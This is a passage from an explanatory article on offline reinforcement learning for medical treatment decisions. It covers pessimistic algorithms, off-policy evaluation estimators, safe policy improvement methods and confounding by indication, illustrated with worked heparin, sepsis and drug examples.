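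Pessimism can also lead to the wrong choice. If B works for 90% of patients, the cautious choice will produce 20 fewer successes in every 100 patients. B would overtake A after 14 successes in a row, but an offline algorithm can't give B to anyone. An online algorithm would add an amount for uncertainty instead of subtracting it, so it would try B first. Jin and colleagues point out that the pessimistic penalty is the online exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

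With no penalty, the algorithm picks the treatment with the best success rate in the records, but with a very large penalty it picks the one with the most records, which is the same as copying clinicians' most common choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that when the algorithm makes only one such choice, no single penalty setting is best both when clinicians usually choose well and when they don't. However, when there are at least two types of patient and the algorithm makes one choice for each, a single penalty rule achieves the best possible rate of learning for records of any quality.

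### Pessimistic value iteration

Treatment usually involves a series of decisions, and pessimism has to apply to all of them. Rashidinejad and colleagues combined it with value iteration, a classical method that works out the value of each state by repeatedly looking one step ahead. In outline, their algorithm, VI-LCB (value iteration with a lower confidence bound), works as follows:

1. Count how often each state and action occur together in the records. Call this count N(s, a), and use it to estimate P̂(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state.
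2. Set a penalty b(s, a) that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a).
3. Start with V(s) = 0 everywhere, and calculate Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − b(s, a), where the sum covers all next states.
4. Set V(s) to the highest Q(s, a) in that state, unless the previous V(s) was higher.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle, and return the policy that produced them.

Because each update uses the values of later states, penalties on later decisions also lower the values of earlier ones. A common first dose loses value if it tends to lead to states where clinicians have little experience of what to do next. An algorithm that only checked whether each dose was common would not account for this.

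The proof first shows that, with high probability, the penalty is larger than the estimation error for every state and action. When this holds, the calculated V(s) is never higher than the true value of the learned policy. The proof then shows that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about twice the total penalty the best policy would incur.

The treatment example shows why only the best policy's penalties matter. If A is the better treatment, a pessimistic choice loses at most 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 with high probability. If B is better, the bound is 2 × 0.61 = 1.22, which is uninformative because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only when clinicians have often used the best treatment.

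For a whole MDP, the bound on the expected shortfall is

V* − V^π̂ ≤ c √(S C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N))

V* is the value of the best policy and V^π̂ the value of the learned one, both averaged over the patients' starting states. S is the number of states, C* the single-policy coefficient, and N the total number of recorded decisions. The term 1/(1 − γ) is effectively the number of decisions the policy looks ahead, and c combines a constant and some logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of records halves the limit. If C* is ten times larger, keeping the same limit requires ten times as many records.

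Later work improved the dependence on the number of decisions. Chen and colleagues present a proof that

N ≈ S C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

recorded decisions are enough to come within ε of the best policy, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The improvement comes partly from a penalty that takes account of how much the outcomes of each action vary. With γ at 0.9, the change from a fifth power to a third reduces the required data by a factor of 100. For 50 patient states, a C* of 10 and an error of one in-range reading, the formula gives 500,000 recorded decisions. Chen and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer in the worst case.

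Learning from good records can take fewer samples than learning from a perfect simulator. An algorithm that samples a simulator evenly needs S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples, where A is the number of actions. If there are five infusion rates and C* is 2, learning from the records takes fewer samples because good clinicians have concentrated on the doses that matter. However, the simulator's guarantee applies to every starting state, while the guarantee for records applies only to the average over starting states.

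### What the proofs assume about the records

Jin, Yang and Wang developed a similar method, pessimistic value iteration, without assuming any particular level of coverage. They divided an offline algorithm's shortfall into three parts. The first is ordinary calculation error. The second, which they call spurious correlation, comes from irrelevant actions that look good by chance, as B did. The third is intrinsic uncertainty, the lack of data about what the best policy would do. Pessimism removes spurious correlation, but they proved that no algorithm can remove intrinsic uncertainty, and in this sense the learned policy is the "best effort" that the dataset allows.

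Their result applies whenever the penalty is what they call an uncertainty quantifier. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the condition that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimated update for every state, action and step. Here ξ is the accepted chance of failure. The penalty doesn't have to be based on counts, as long as it provably satisfies this condition.

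Jin and colleagues assume that the dataset is "compliant" with the MDP, meaning that the reward and next state depend only on the recorded state and action, however the clinicians chose that action. They describe the assumption as minimal, and it is for data from a well-designed experiment. In ordinary hospital records, confounding often violates it. If clinicians gave treatment A mainly to healthier patients, its success rate would be inflated, but its pessimistic score would still be 0.66 because the penalty reflects how many patients received A, not why they received it.

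The proofs also assume that future patients respond as past ones did. Chen and colleagues describe a separate field, distributionally robust RL, that relaxes this assumption. The designer specifies how far the transition probabilities might differ from the estimated ones, and the algorithm scores each policy by its worst value within that range. A hospital could use this approach when a policy is learned from another hospital's records. But the sampling model that Chen and colleagues use for this problem supplies equal numbers of samples for every action in every state, which no hospital's records do.

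### When good coverage is not enough

The formulas above apply to problems with a finite list of states, where the algorithm can keep a separate count for each. Real patients differ in weight, age, blood pressure and dozens of other measurements, so almost no two are in the same state. Algorithms must therefore generalise from similar patients, usually by fitting a function that predicts value from the measurements. The amount of data required might then depend on the complexity of the function rather than the number of states, as it does in ordinary prediction problems.

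This hope fails in offline RL even under assumptions that look generous. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of known features, such as weight and latest aPTT, and that the data vary well in every direction of those features. A modest amount of data would then suffice for a single decision, but they proved that for a series of decisions the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the series, even to estimate the value of one given policy.

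This happens because errors multiply as the algorithm works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. If each step doubled the error, 12 heparin decisions would multiply it by 2¹² = 4,096. Error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so compensating would take about 17 million times as many records.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result. It assumes the strong form of concentrability, in which the data cover every policy well, and realizability, meaning that the family of functions the algorithm can choose from contains the correct value function. Even then, any algorithm may need a number of samples that grows with the number of states, or exponentially with some other quantity in the problem. When the states are combinations of continuous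 measurements, their number is effectively unlimited.

These worst-case results show that good coverage and a sufficiently flexible model are not enough to derive a useful general guarantee. The results concern specially constructed problems, so they do not rule out learning from a particular hospital's records.

Stronger assumptions about the problem can restore the guarantee. Jin and colleagues assumed that the rewards and transition probabilities, not just the resulting values, are linear in known features. Under this assumption, their algorithm matches the best possible rate up to factors that depend on the number of features and decisions. Many other proofs assume completeness, which requires the family of functions to contain the result of every update the algorithm might make. This stops representation errors from building up, but Steier notes that it can rarely be checked in practice.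 For linear models, Steier suggests testing whether the prediction errors on new data grow with the number of decisions, but the test uses data from randomly chosen actions, which hospitals lack.

Steier also lists offline RL with a family of functions that may not contain the true one as an open problem, since existing guarantees assume that it does. Chen and colleagues report that, even for finite problems, pessimistic versions of Q-learning, which save memory by not modeling transitions, are not yet known to reach the best possible rate in every case.

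### The algorithms that people actually use

Practical offline algorithms apply pessimism to neural networks, which have no count N(s, a) for calculating a penalty. Three of the best-known approaches use different substitutes for the count.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes what the network is trained to do. Besides fitting the usual Q-learning targets, the network must minimise

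α × (average of log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) for recorded actions)

The first average is a smooth version of the highest estimate among all actions in each recorded state. Training therefore lowers the estimate for any action rated highly and raises the estimates for recorded actions. If no clinician gave an overrated dose, its estimate is only lowered. The weight α controls the strength of this effect. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough α keeps the estimated value of the policy below its true value. But a large α also keeps the policy closer to what clinicians already do.

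Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine published in 2021, never evaluates the network on unrecorded actions. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with an estimate of how well the better recorded actions do in similar states. It gets this estimate by fitting each state's value with a larger penalty for guessing too low than for guessing too high. A setting τ controls the imbalance. At 0.5, the estimate is the average value of the recorded actions, and as τ nears 1, it approaches the value of the best one. IQL then trains its policy by copying the records, with more weight on actions that did better than expected. It can still combine the good parts of different treatments, because value estimates pass back from later states to earlier ones.

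Model-based methods learn to predict the next state and then train a policy inside the learned model. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues (2020), trains several such models and treats a state-action pair as unknown when their predictions differ by more than a set amount. Reaching an unknown pair ends the simulated episode with a large penalty, so the policy learns to avoid it. These endings resemble the dead ends in the fixed exploration design described earlier, but MOReL identifies them by disagreement between models instead of a count. Disagreement is a weaker test than a count because models trained on the same records can all make the same wrong prediction.

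All three follow the logic of the proved algorithms, but the proofs do not apply to the deep networks used in practice. VI-LCB's guarantee requires a penalty provably larger than the error, and nobody can usually show that α, τ or the disagreement threshold ensures this for a deep network. The success of these methods on benchmarks is evidence that pessimism is a useful design principle, but it does not bound the harm that a particular policy might do to a patient.

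*Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), on sequences of treatment decisions, reports that pessimistic value iteration was highly sensitive to the constant that scales its penalty, even in a toy example. The best type of algorithm seems to depend on the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues cite experiments in which methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy did better on near-expert data, while model-based methods did better on randomly collected data. Hospital records probably fall somewhere in between, and where they fall may vary by drug.

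Researchers working with simulated robots can train many policies, run each one and keep the best. Doing the same with patients would require the trials that offline RL is meant to avoid. A hospital has to choose among the policies using only its records, so it needs a way to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has tried.

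## Estimating a new policy's value from old records

### Reweighting the patients in the records

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) means estimating one policy's value from records that another policy produced. A hospital can't evaluate an untried dosing policy by averaging the outcomes in its records, because that average is the value of the doses its clinicians chose.

Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Suppose clinicians gave a certain dose to one in four patients in some state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each patient who received that dose then counts four times. Over a series of decisions, these weights multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimator as

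V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙ Rₙ, with wₙ = Π π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the total reward of patient n. For each of that patient's decisions, the product Π includes the probability that the new policy π_e would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy π_b would. The estimate is correct on average if the clinicians' probabilities are right and clinicians sometimes took each action that the new policy might take.

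Very few records are usable when a treatment involves many decisions. Suppose a treatment has ten decisions, each with two options that clinicians use equally often, and the new policy always picks one particular option in each state. A record matches the policy on all ten decisions with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. Of 10,000 records, about ten will match. Each of those gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get zero.

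If ten records match and seven of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 7 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 72%. But the number of matches also varies by chance, and with 14 matches and ten survivors, the estimate would be 102%. If the true rate is 70%, the estimate's standard error is about 27 percentage points.

Weighted importance sampling removes the impossible values by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

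V̂ = Σ wₙ Rₙ / Σ wₙ

The two estimates above become 7/10 = 70% and 10/14 = 71%, and the standard error falls to about 15 points. The estimate is now biased, but the bias disappears as the number of usable records grows. If only one record matches, for example, the estimate is that patient's outcome. Even with ten matches, seven survivors are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

Frequent rewards make the problem easier. The first aPTT reading depends on only one heparin decision, so about 5,000 of the 10,000 records can help estimate it. About 1,250 can help with the third reading, but only ten with the tenth. Per-decision importance sampling uses this by weighting each reward only for the decisions that came before it. The method doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end of the stay. Gottesman and colleagues give this as one reason all the estimators in this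 family were unreliable for sepsis.

In driving, matching whole records to the new policy is hopeless. Even if human drivers took the policy's action 99% of the time, only about one in 10²⁶ drives of 6,000 decisions would match the policy throughout.

### Effective sample size

Effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records would be about as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula, by the statistician Leslie Kish, is

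ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

Ten records with a weight of 1,024 each have an effective sample size (ESS) of (10 × 1,024)² / (10 × 1,024²) = 10. Unequal weights reduce the ESS. If nine records have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the ESS is 10,000 / 8,290, or about 1.2, because one patient almost determines the result.

Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler count, the number of patients with a non-zero weight. They learned a sepsis policy from intensive-care records and tested it on 3,855 other patients, of whom only 25 on average had a non-zero weight. These patients tended to have short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because clinicians have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action in each state left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight.

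*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates learned policies for preventing clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size (ESS) of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, with a largest single weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The ESS is 0.21% of the number of patients, far below the 10% the paper cites as a common rule of thumb. At 0.21%, a hospital network would need about 480,000 patient records for an ESS of 1,000.

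A common fix is to "soften" the policy so that it takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise. In the ten-decision example, an ε of 0.01 raises the ESS only from about 10 to 12, while an ε of 0.1 raises it to 71. But with an ε of 0.1, the softened policy matches the original policy on all ten decisions for only 35% of patients, so the estimate is for a different policy.

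The weights also depend on how likely clinicians were to take each action. Researchers usually have to estimate these probabilities because nobody recorded them, and the errors multiply with each decision. If a model puts the probability of an action at 45% when it is really 50%, the weight is 2.9 times too large after ten such decisions. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that affects every record equally, but not one that affects only some kinds of patient.

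### Predicting outcomes instead of matching records

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids weights altogether. It fits a model of Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the new policy π afterwards. For each recorded decision, the model learns to predict

target = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum is the average value of the next actions that π might take. Q-learning would instead use the highest estimate among all actions. FQE refits the model with updated targets many times, so that each round accounts for one more future decision. It then averages the predicted values over the patients' starting states.

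The two heparin wards from the previous section show what FQE can add. No patient there started treatment as in ward 1 and continued as in ward 2, so importance sampling has no complete record for evaluating that combination. FQE would combine the two halves and estimate 1.62 in-range readings per patient, which is right only if the Markov assumption holds.

Like Q-learning, FQE must estimate the value of any action missing from the records, but only Q-learning picks the highest estimates. The worst-case results on linear features also apply to FQE, since they hold even for estimating the value of one given policy.

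Another approach is to learn a model of how patients respond to treatment and simulate the new policy with it. When Gottesman and colleagues tried this for sepsis, the estimates were far too high. They scored survival as 100 and death as −100, with a discount factor of 0.95 per interval. The clinicians' policy, with 21% mortality, was worth about 30. Zero mortality with the usual length of stay would have been worth about 51, but the model estimated the learned policy's value at 70.

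Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and corrects it using weighted errors. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, give the formula for one decision:

V̂ = V̂(s) + (π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)) × (r − R̂(s, a))

R̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for the recorded action, and V̂(s) is the predicted reward under the new policy. Suppose clinicians gave each of two drugs to 50 patients, and the new policy would always give the second. A model predicts that the second drug works for 60% of patients, but the drug worked for 40 of the 50 who received it. Each patient who received it has a weight of 2. Averaged over all 100 patients, the correction is 2 × (40 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.2, which raises the estimate from 60% to the observed 80%.

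If the model had been right, the corrections would have averaged zero, even with the wrong weights. The estimate therefore needs only the model or the clinicians' probabilities to be right, not both. It also tends to vary less than importance sampling, because a good model's errors are smaller than the rewards. For a series of decisions, the method applies the same correction at every step, replacing r with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The weights again multiply across steps, so a long treatment can bring back most of the variance.

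### How a dangerous policy can score well

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is least reliable for policies that do what clinicians avoid. Suppose a hospital has records of 900 moderately ill patients, 90 of whom died, and 100 severely ill patients, 40 of whom died. Clinicians treated all the severely ill patients, and without treatment 90 of them would have died. A new policy treats moderately ill patients as the clinicians did but never treats the severely ill.

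| | Mortality |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' policy, from the records | 13% |
| New policy, by weighted importance sampling | 10% |
| New policy, if the hospital used it | 18% |

All 100 severely ill patients have a weight of zero, because the new policy would not have treated them. The estimate therefore covers only the moderately ill. The records include no severely ill patients who went untreated, so the estimate leaves out the deaths that the new policy would cause by not treating them.

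Slightly better coverage might not help. If clinicians had left one of the 100 severely ill patients untreated, that patient would have a weight of 100 and represent the whole group. The estimated mortality would be 9% if the patient survived and 19% if the patient died. Clinicians may also have withheld treatment because they saw that this patient was recovering, in which case survival would be weak evidence of how the others would have fared without treatment.

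With ordinary importance sampling, the result depends on how the designer codes the reward. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the missing patients lower the new policy's score to 0.81, below the clinicians' 0.87. If the reward is 0 for survival and −1 for death, the new policy scores −0.09 and looks better than the clinicians, who score −0.13. A method meant to provide a guarantee should therefore use rewards that are never negative, so that missing patients can only make a policy look worse.

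Gottesman and colleagues found this kind of failure in real data. In one comparison, a policy of never giving sepsis patients fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) appeared to beat the clinicians, the learned policy and random treatment. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy throughout were those who had received neither, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

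They also tested a popular informal check, which plots mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but policies of random treatment and no treatment produced similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will look good on this test.

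### How the estimators compare

To measure how well OPE works, researchers need to know each policy's true value, so they usually use simulations. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) used a sepsis simulator with eight possible treatments and up to 20 decisions per patient. They trained 96 policies with different network sizes and settings, then ranked them using 10,000 other simulated patients. The table gives the correlation between each ranking and the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

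| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of patients | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learner's own value estimates | below 0.3 |

The last row matters most for anyone reading claims about a new policy. A learner's own estimates include the overestimates that led it to choose its actions. FQE, which evaluates the finished policy on separate patients, gave much better estimates.

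The doubly robust method did worse than either of the methods it combines, despite its theoretical advantage. Tang and Wiens suggest several likely causes, including limited data and errors in the estimated behaviour policy. The doubly robust method's top-ranked policy sometimes scored more than 0.5 below the best policy, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. But every method's top five usually included a near-best policy.

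FQE also takes the most computation, because it must fit a new series of models for every policy. Tang and Wiens therefore tried using weighted importance sampling to narrow the 96 policies to 24, then FQE to choose among those. The final choice was at least as good as with FQE alone.

These tests were easier than the problem a hospital faces. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so the data covered every action, and the system had access to everything that affected the outcome. Ranking policies is also easier than estimating their values. The learned model ranked the policies fairly well even though it gave nearly all of them scores close to zero. A hospital needs to know whether the top policy is better than its clinicians, and a good ranking of the candidates can't establish that.

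Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value adds another bias. Suppose 1,000 policies would each save 70% of patients, and each estimate has an independent standard error of five points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 86% on average. In practice, the estimates use the same patients' records, so their errors are not independent and the bias is smaller, but it is still upward.

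In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) produced 138,240 policies for ventilator settings from 1,118 intensive-care admissions, and 17,182 of them scored well. They then rescored the high-scoring policies with different weights on long-term outcomes, such as survival, and on short-term measures of breathing, and 44% did poorly. The apparent success of those policies had depended on one way of adding up the reward, and there is no agreed formula for doing so.

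### High-confidence policy improvement

An algorithm can calculate a lower bound on a policy's value, rather than a single estimate, and recommend the policy only if the bound is high enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents such an algorithm, based on importance sampling. The user sets a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and a risk δ. The algorithm guarantees that the probability of returning a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

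The algorithm first uses a fifth of the records to choose one promising candidate policy. It then tests that candidate once on the remaining four-fifths, which avoids the bias from picking the best of many scores. If the lower bound computed from these remaining records reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays in use.

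The strictest version of the bound needs no assumption about the shape of the data. For n test records, it is

mean(X) − √(2 ln(2/δ) s² / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

X is each record's weighted outcome, capped at c, and s² is the variance of X. In the ten-decision example, with c at 1,024 and δ at 5%, the two penalties for 10,000 records add up to about 1.6. Since no survival rate can exceed 1, the bound is below zero and the algorithm would reject even a perfect policy. Reducing the penalties to a total of 0.05 would take about 2.5 million records.

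Smaller policy changes need far less data to evaluate. The algorithm can mix the candidate policy with the current one and choose the proportion by cross-validation. If clinicians use two options equally and the new policy shifts each choice from 50% to 55%, the ESS after ten decisions is about 9,050 out of 10,000. If the shift is to 75%, the ESS is about 1,070. A hospital's records can therefore provide strong evidence about modest changes even when they provide almost none about radical ones.

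Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid, digital advertising and Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. On Mountain Car, the method using the strict bound found an improvement with 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with cross-validation. A looser bound, based on repeatedly resampling the data, needed as few as 50, though its error rate can exceed δ. With δ set to 5%, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in the other two problems.

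The guarantee requires that future cases resemble past ones and that the records include the old policy's probability of choosing each action. An advertising system can log those probabilities, but clinicians don't record them. The guarantee also weakens with repeated policy updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit on the chance of at least one error in k rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the limit for a single round. With monthly updates and a δ of 5%, the limit after a year is 60%, though the true risk may be lower.

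A better estimator can make the test less restrictive. In another Mountain Car experiment, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports much larger improvements when a doubly robust estimate replaced importance sampling in a similar test, with no apparent loss of safety. The test's lower bound was the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, and smaller multiples made the choices less safe.

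### Changing only what the records cover well

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, an algorithm that prevents the learner from changing the old policy wherever data are scarce, rather than testing a finished policy.

SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state. If an action's count is below a chosen threshold, the new policy must take it as often as the old one did. Suppose that in one state, clinicians gave a low dose to 60 patients, a standard dose to 37 and a high dose to three. With a threshold of ten, the new policy keeps the 3% chance of a high dose and assigns the remaining 97% to whichever of the other two doses has the higher estimated value. If every count is below the threshold, the policy doesn't change in that state.

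The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true value is at most ζ below the old policy's. A higher threshold reduces ζ but leaves less room for improvement. If there is too little data everywhere, the algorithm returns the old policy.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of ten in its experiments because it gave the best compromise. But by the Hoeffding bound from the previous section, a success rate estimated from ten patients could be 39 percentage points too high, at 95% confidence. A threshold that works well in experiments may therefore be much too low for a useful proof.

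Clinicians presumably had reasons for giving the high dose to those three patients, but a new policy that copies how often they did so would give it to a random 3%. A variant of SPIBB can drop rare actions that look worse than average, but the proof covers only the version that keeps them.

The original method requires the old policy's probabilities. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proves guarantees for a version that estimates them from the records. Simão also reduces the amount of data needed by orders of magnitude in problems where each part of the state depends on only a few others. A designer could use this if, for example, blood sugar depended on insulin and meals but not on most other measured variables.

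### Seldonian algorithms

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, provide the guarantee described in the first section that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy won't increase a harm the user has specified. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published the mature version of this framework in 2019 in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.

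Like the 2015 method, the algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and another part to test it, and it returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails. In the 2019 version of the simulated insulin test, each record covered one day. The old dosing policy stayed in use until the data supported a change, which took one to five months.

The standard algorithm that did badly in this test used importance sampling to estimate every policy's value and returned the policy with the highest estimate. The Seldonian algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, but this doesn't rule out a true failure rate as high as 1.5%.

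The short records made the test easier because the weights did not multiply over a long treatment. Thomas and colleagues call the insulin algorithm "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that its guarantee depends on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that averages are normally distributed. Avoiding such assumptions can require much more data. In the team's separate test on predicting job applicants' ability without bias, the strict algorithm needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the quasi-Seldonian one needed about 10,000.

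### Deciding when to switch

A hospital that keeps collecting records must decide when it has enough evidence to replace its current policy. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, describe a system that makes this decision after each batch of records. It trains a new policy on part of the batch and uses the rest to calculate a lower bound on that policy's value. If the bound exceeds the old policy's value, the new policy is ready for deployment. Otherwise, the system requests more data. The bound comes from resampling, so the stated risk is approximate.

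Each round uses new test records, so each individual test is valid, but testing continues until a candidate passes. Suppose 20 candidates are all slightly worse than the current policy, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A hospital could limit the overall risk to 5% by allowing only a 0.25% risk in each round, but it would then need more records before it could adopt a policy that is better. Patients would continue to receive the worse treatment while the hospital collected those records.

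Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers who present evidence for such a decision to report the effective sample size and examine the distribution of weights. They also recommend that policies stay close to what clinicians already do and use only actions with enough data, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". They think a realistic aim is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments", or to find small changes worth testing. Several of them published guidelines for RL in healthcare in *Nature Medicine* a year later.

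They also want clinicians to check the reward, the policy and the way the system summarises a patient. Their own experiment shows why the summary matters. They grouped sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy from the clusters, then repeated this with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% when they used 200 clusters. A hospital that evaluated only one of these policies would not learn how much its recommendations depended on the random starting point.

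The 2026 stroke study also checked whether its estimators agreed. Even with each weight limited to ten, the doubly robust estimate differed from FQE by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. When the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007. Disagreement is a good reason not to switch to the new policy. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both estimators use the same records and can share the same error if those records omit the reasons for treatment.

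## Hidden causes and wrong timing in clinical records

### A harmless drug that looks deadly

A drug can look dangerous in the records only because doctors reserve it for the severely ill. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 mildly ill patients, 10% of whom die, and 1,000 severely ill patients, 50% of whom die. A certain drug has no effect on anyone. Doctors give it to a quarter of the mildly ill and three quarters of the severely ill.

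| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 250 | 25 | 750 | 75 |
| Severely ill | 750 | 375 | 250 | 125 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

The drug appears to double the death rate. If the records include severity, an algorithm can compare patients who were equally ill, and the difference disappears. But if doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and didn't record it, the algorithm has only the bottom row and will learn to withhold the drug. It would make the same choice if the drug prevented a tenth of deaths, because recorded mortality would then be 36% with the drug and 20% without it.

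*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study from the previous section, reports that among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, those who received anticoagulants had more repeat strokes and similar events than those who did not. The difference was one percentage point (p = 0.019), even after statistical adjustment. Anticoagulants prevent clots, so the study attributes the result to confounding by indication. The treated patients had had more severe strokes, and the comparison group had only 527 patients.

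Standard off-policy evaluation assumes that the records include everything that affected both the clinicians' choices and the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider this assumption almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown. Their example is emergency patients with sepsis, who often have no previous record at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore antibiotics, and it also makes the patient more likely to die. The delay would then look more harmful in the records than it was.

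### Why pessimism does not repair this

Pessimism penalises an action for having few records, but the harmless drug has many. Survival was 60% with the drug and 80% without it, and the Hoeffding penalty for 1,000 patients is about four percentage points for both options. The pessimistic scores are therefore about 56% and 76%, so the algorithm still rejects the drug.

Pessimism can indirectly limit the damage by discouraging a policy from doing things that clinicians rarely do. This protection is weak when clinicians often use both options. In the example, 250 severely ill patients went without the drug, so a policy that withheld it from everyone would have good coverage.

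### Bounds on the effect of hidden causes

Since the records can't reveal a hidden cause, researchers can instead assume a limit on its influence and calculate the range of values that a policy might have. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, express the limit as a number Γ, which is at least 1:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given s and u) / (odds of the action given s) ≤ Γ

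Here, s is the recorded state and u is whatever else the clinician knew. If Γ is 1, the hidden information had no influence on treatment. In the drug example, half of all patients received the drug, so the odds of receiving it in the records are 1 to 1. The true odds were 3 to 1 for the severely ill and 1 to 3 for the mildly ill, so Γ is 3.

Importance sampling would give every patient in the example a weight of 2, because each option had a probability of one half. If Γ is 3, the true probability for any patient could range from one quarter to three quarters, so the weight could range from 1.33 to 4. The highest possible mortality comes from giving the largest weights to the patients who died, and the lowest from giving those weights to the survivors. In both cases, the weights for each option must still add up to 2,000 patients.

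| Assumed Γ | Mortality if everyone received the drug | Mortality if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 30–55% | 15–30% |
| 3 | 27–60% | 13–40% |

True mortality is 30% with or without the drug. When Γ reaches 2, the two ranges meet, and the records no longer show that the drug is harmful. Statisticians call this threshold the conclusion's design sensitivity. A hospital could require a new policy's advantage to hold at every Γ its clinicians consider plausible, which is a much stricter test than a good score at Γ = 1.

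However, no amount of data can establish the right value of Γ, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with the doctors who made the decisions. Anyone who believed that Γ was at most 1.5 would still have rejected the harmless drug.

The bounds also become very wide when hidden causes affect many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues demonstrate this with a case in which treatment has no effect. Half of the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and the others always have a bad one. Suppose doctors treat patients with the trait 52.4% of the time at each decision and the others 47.6% of the time. After 12 decisions, a patient with the trait is 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times as likely as one without it to have received treatment every time. Off-policy evaluation will therefore estimate, even with unlimited records, that 76% of patients have a good outcome under constant treatment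 and 24% under no treatment, when the true figure is 50% for both.

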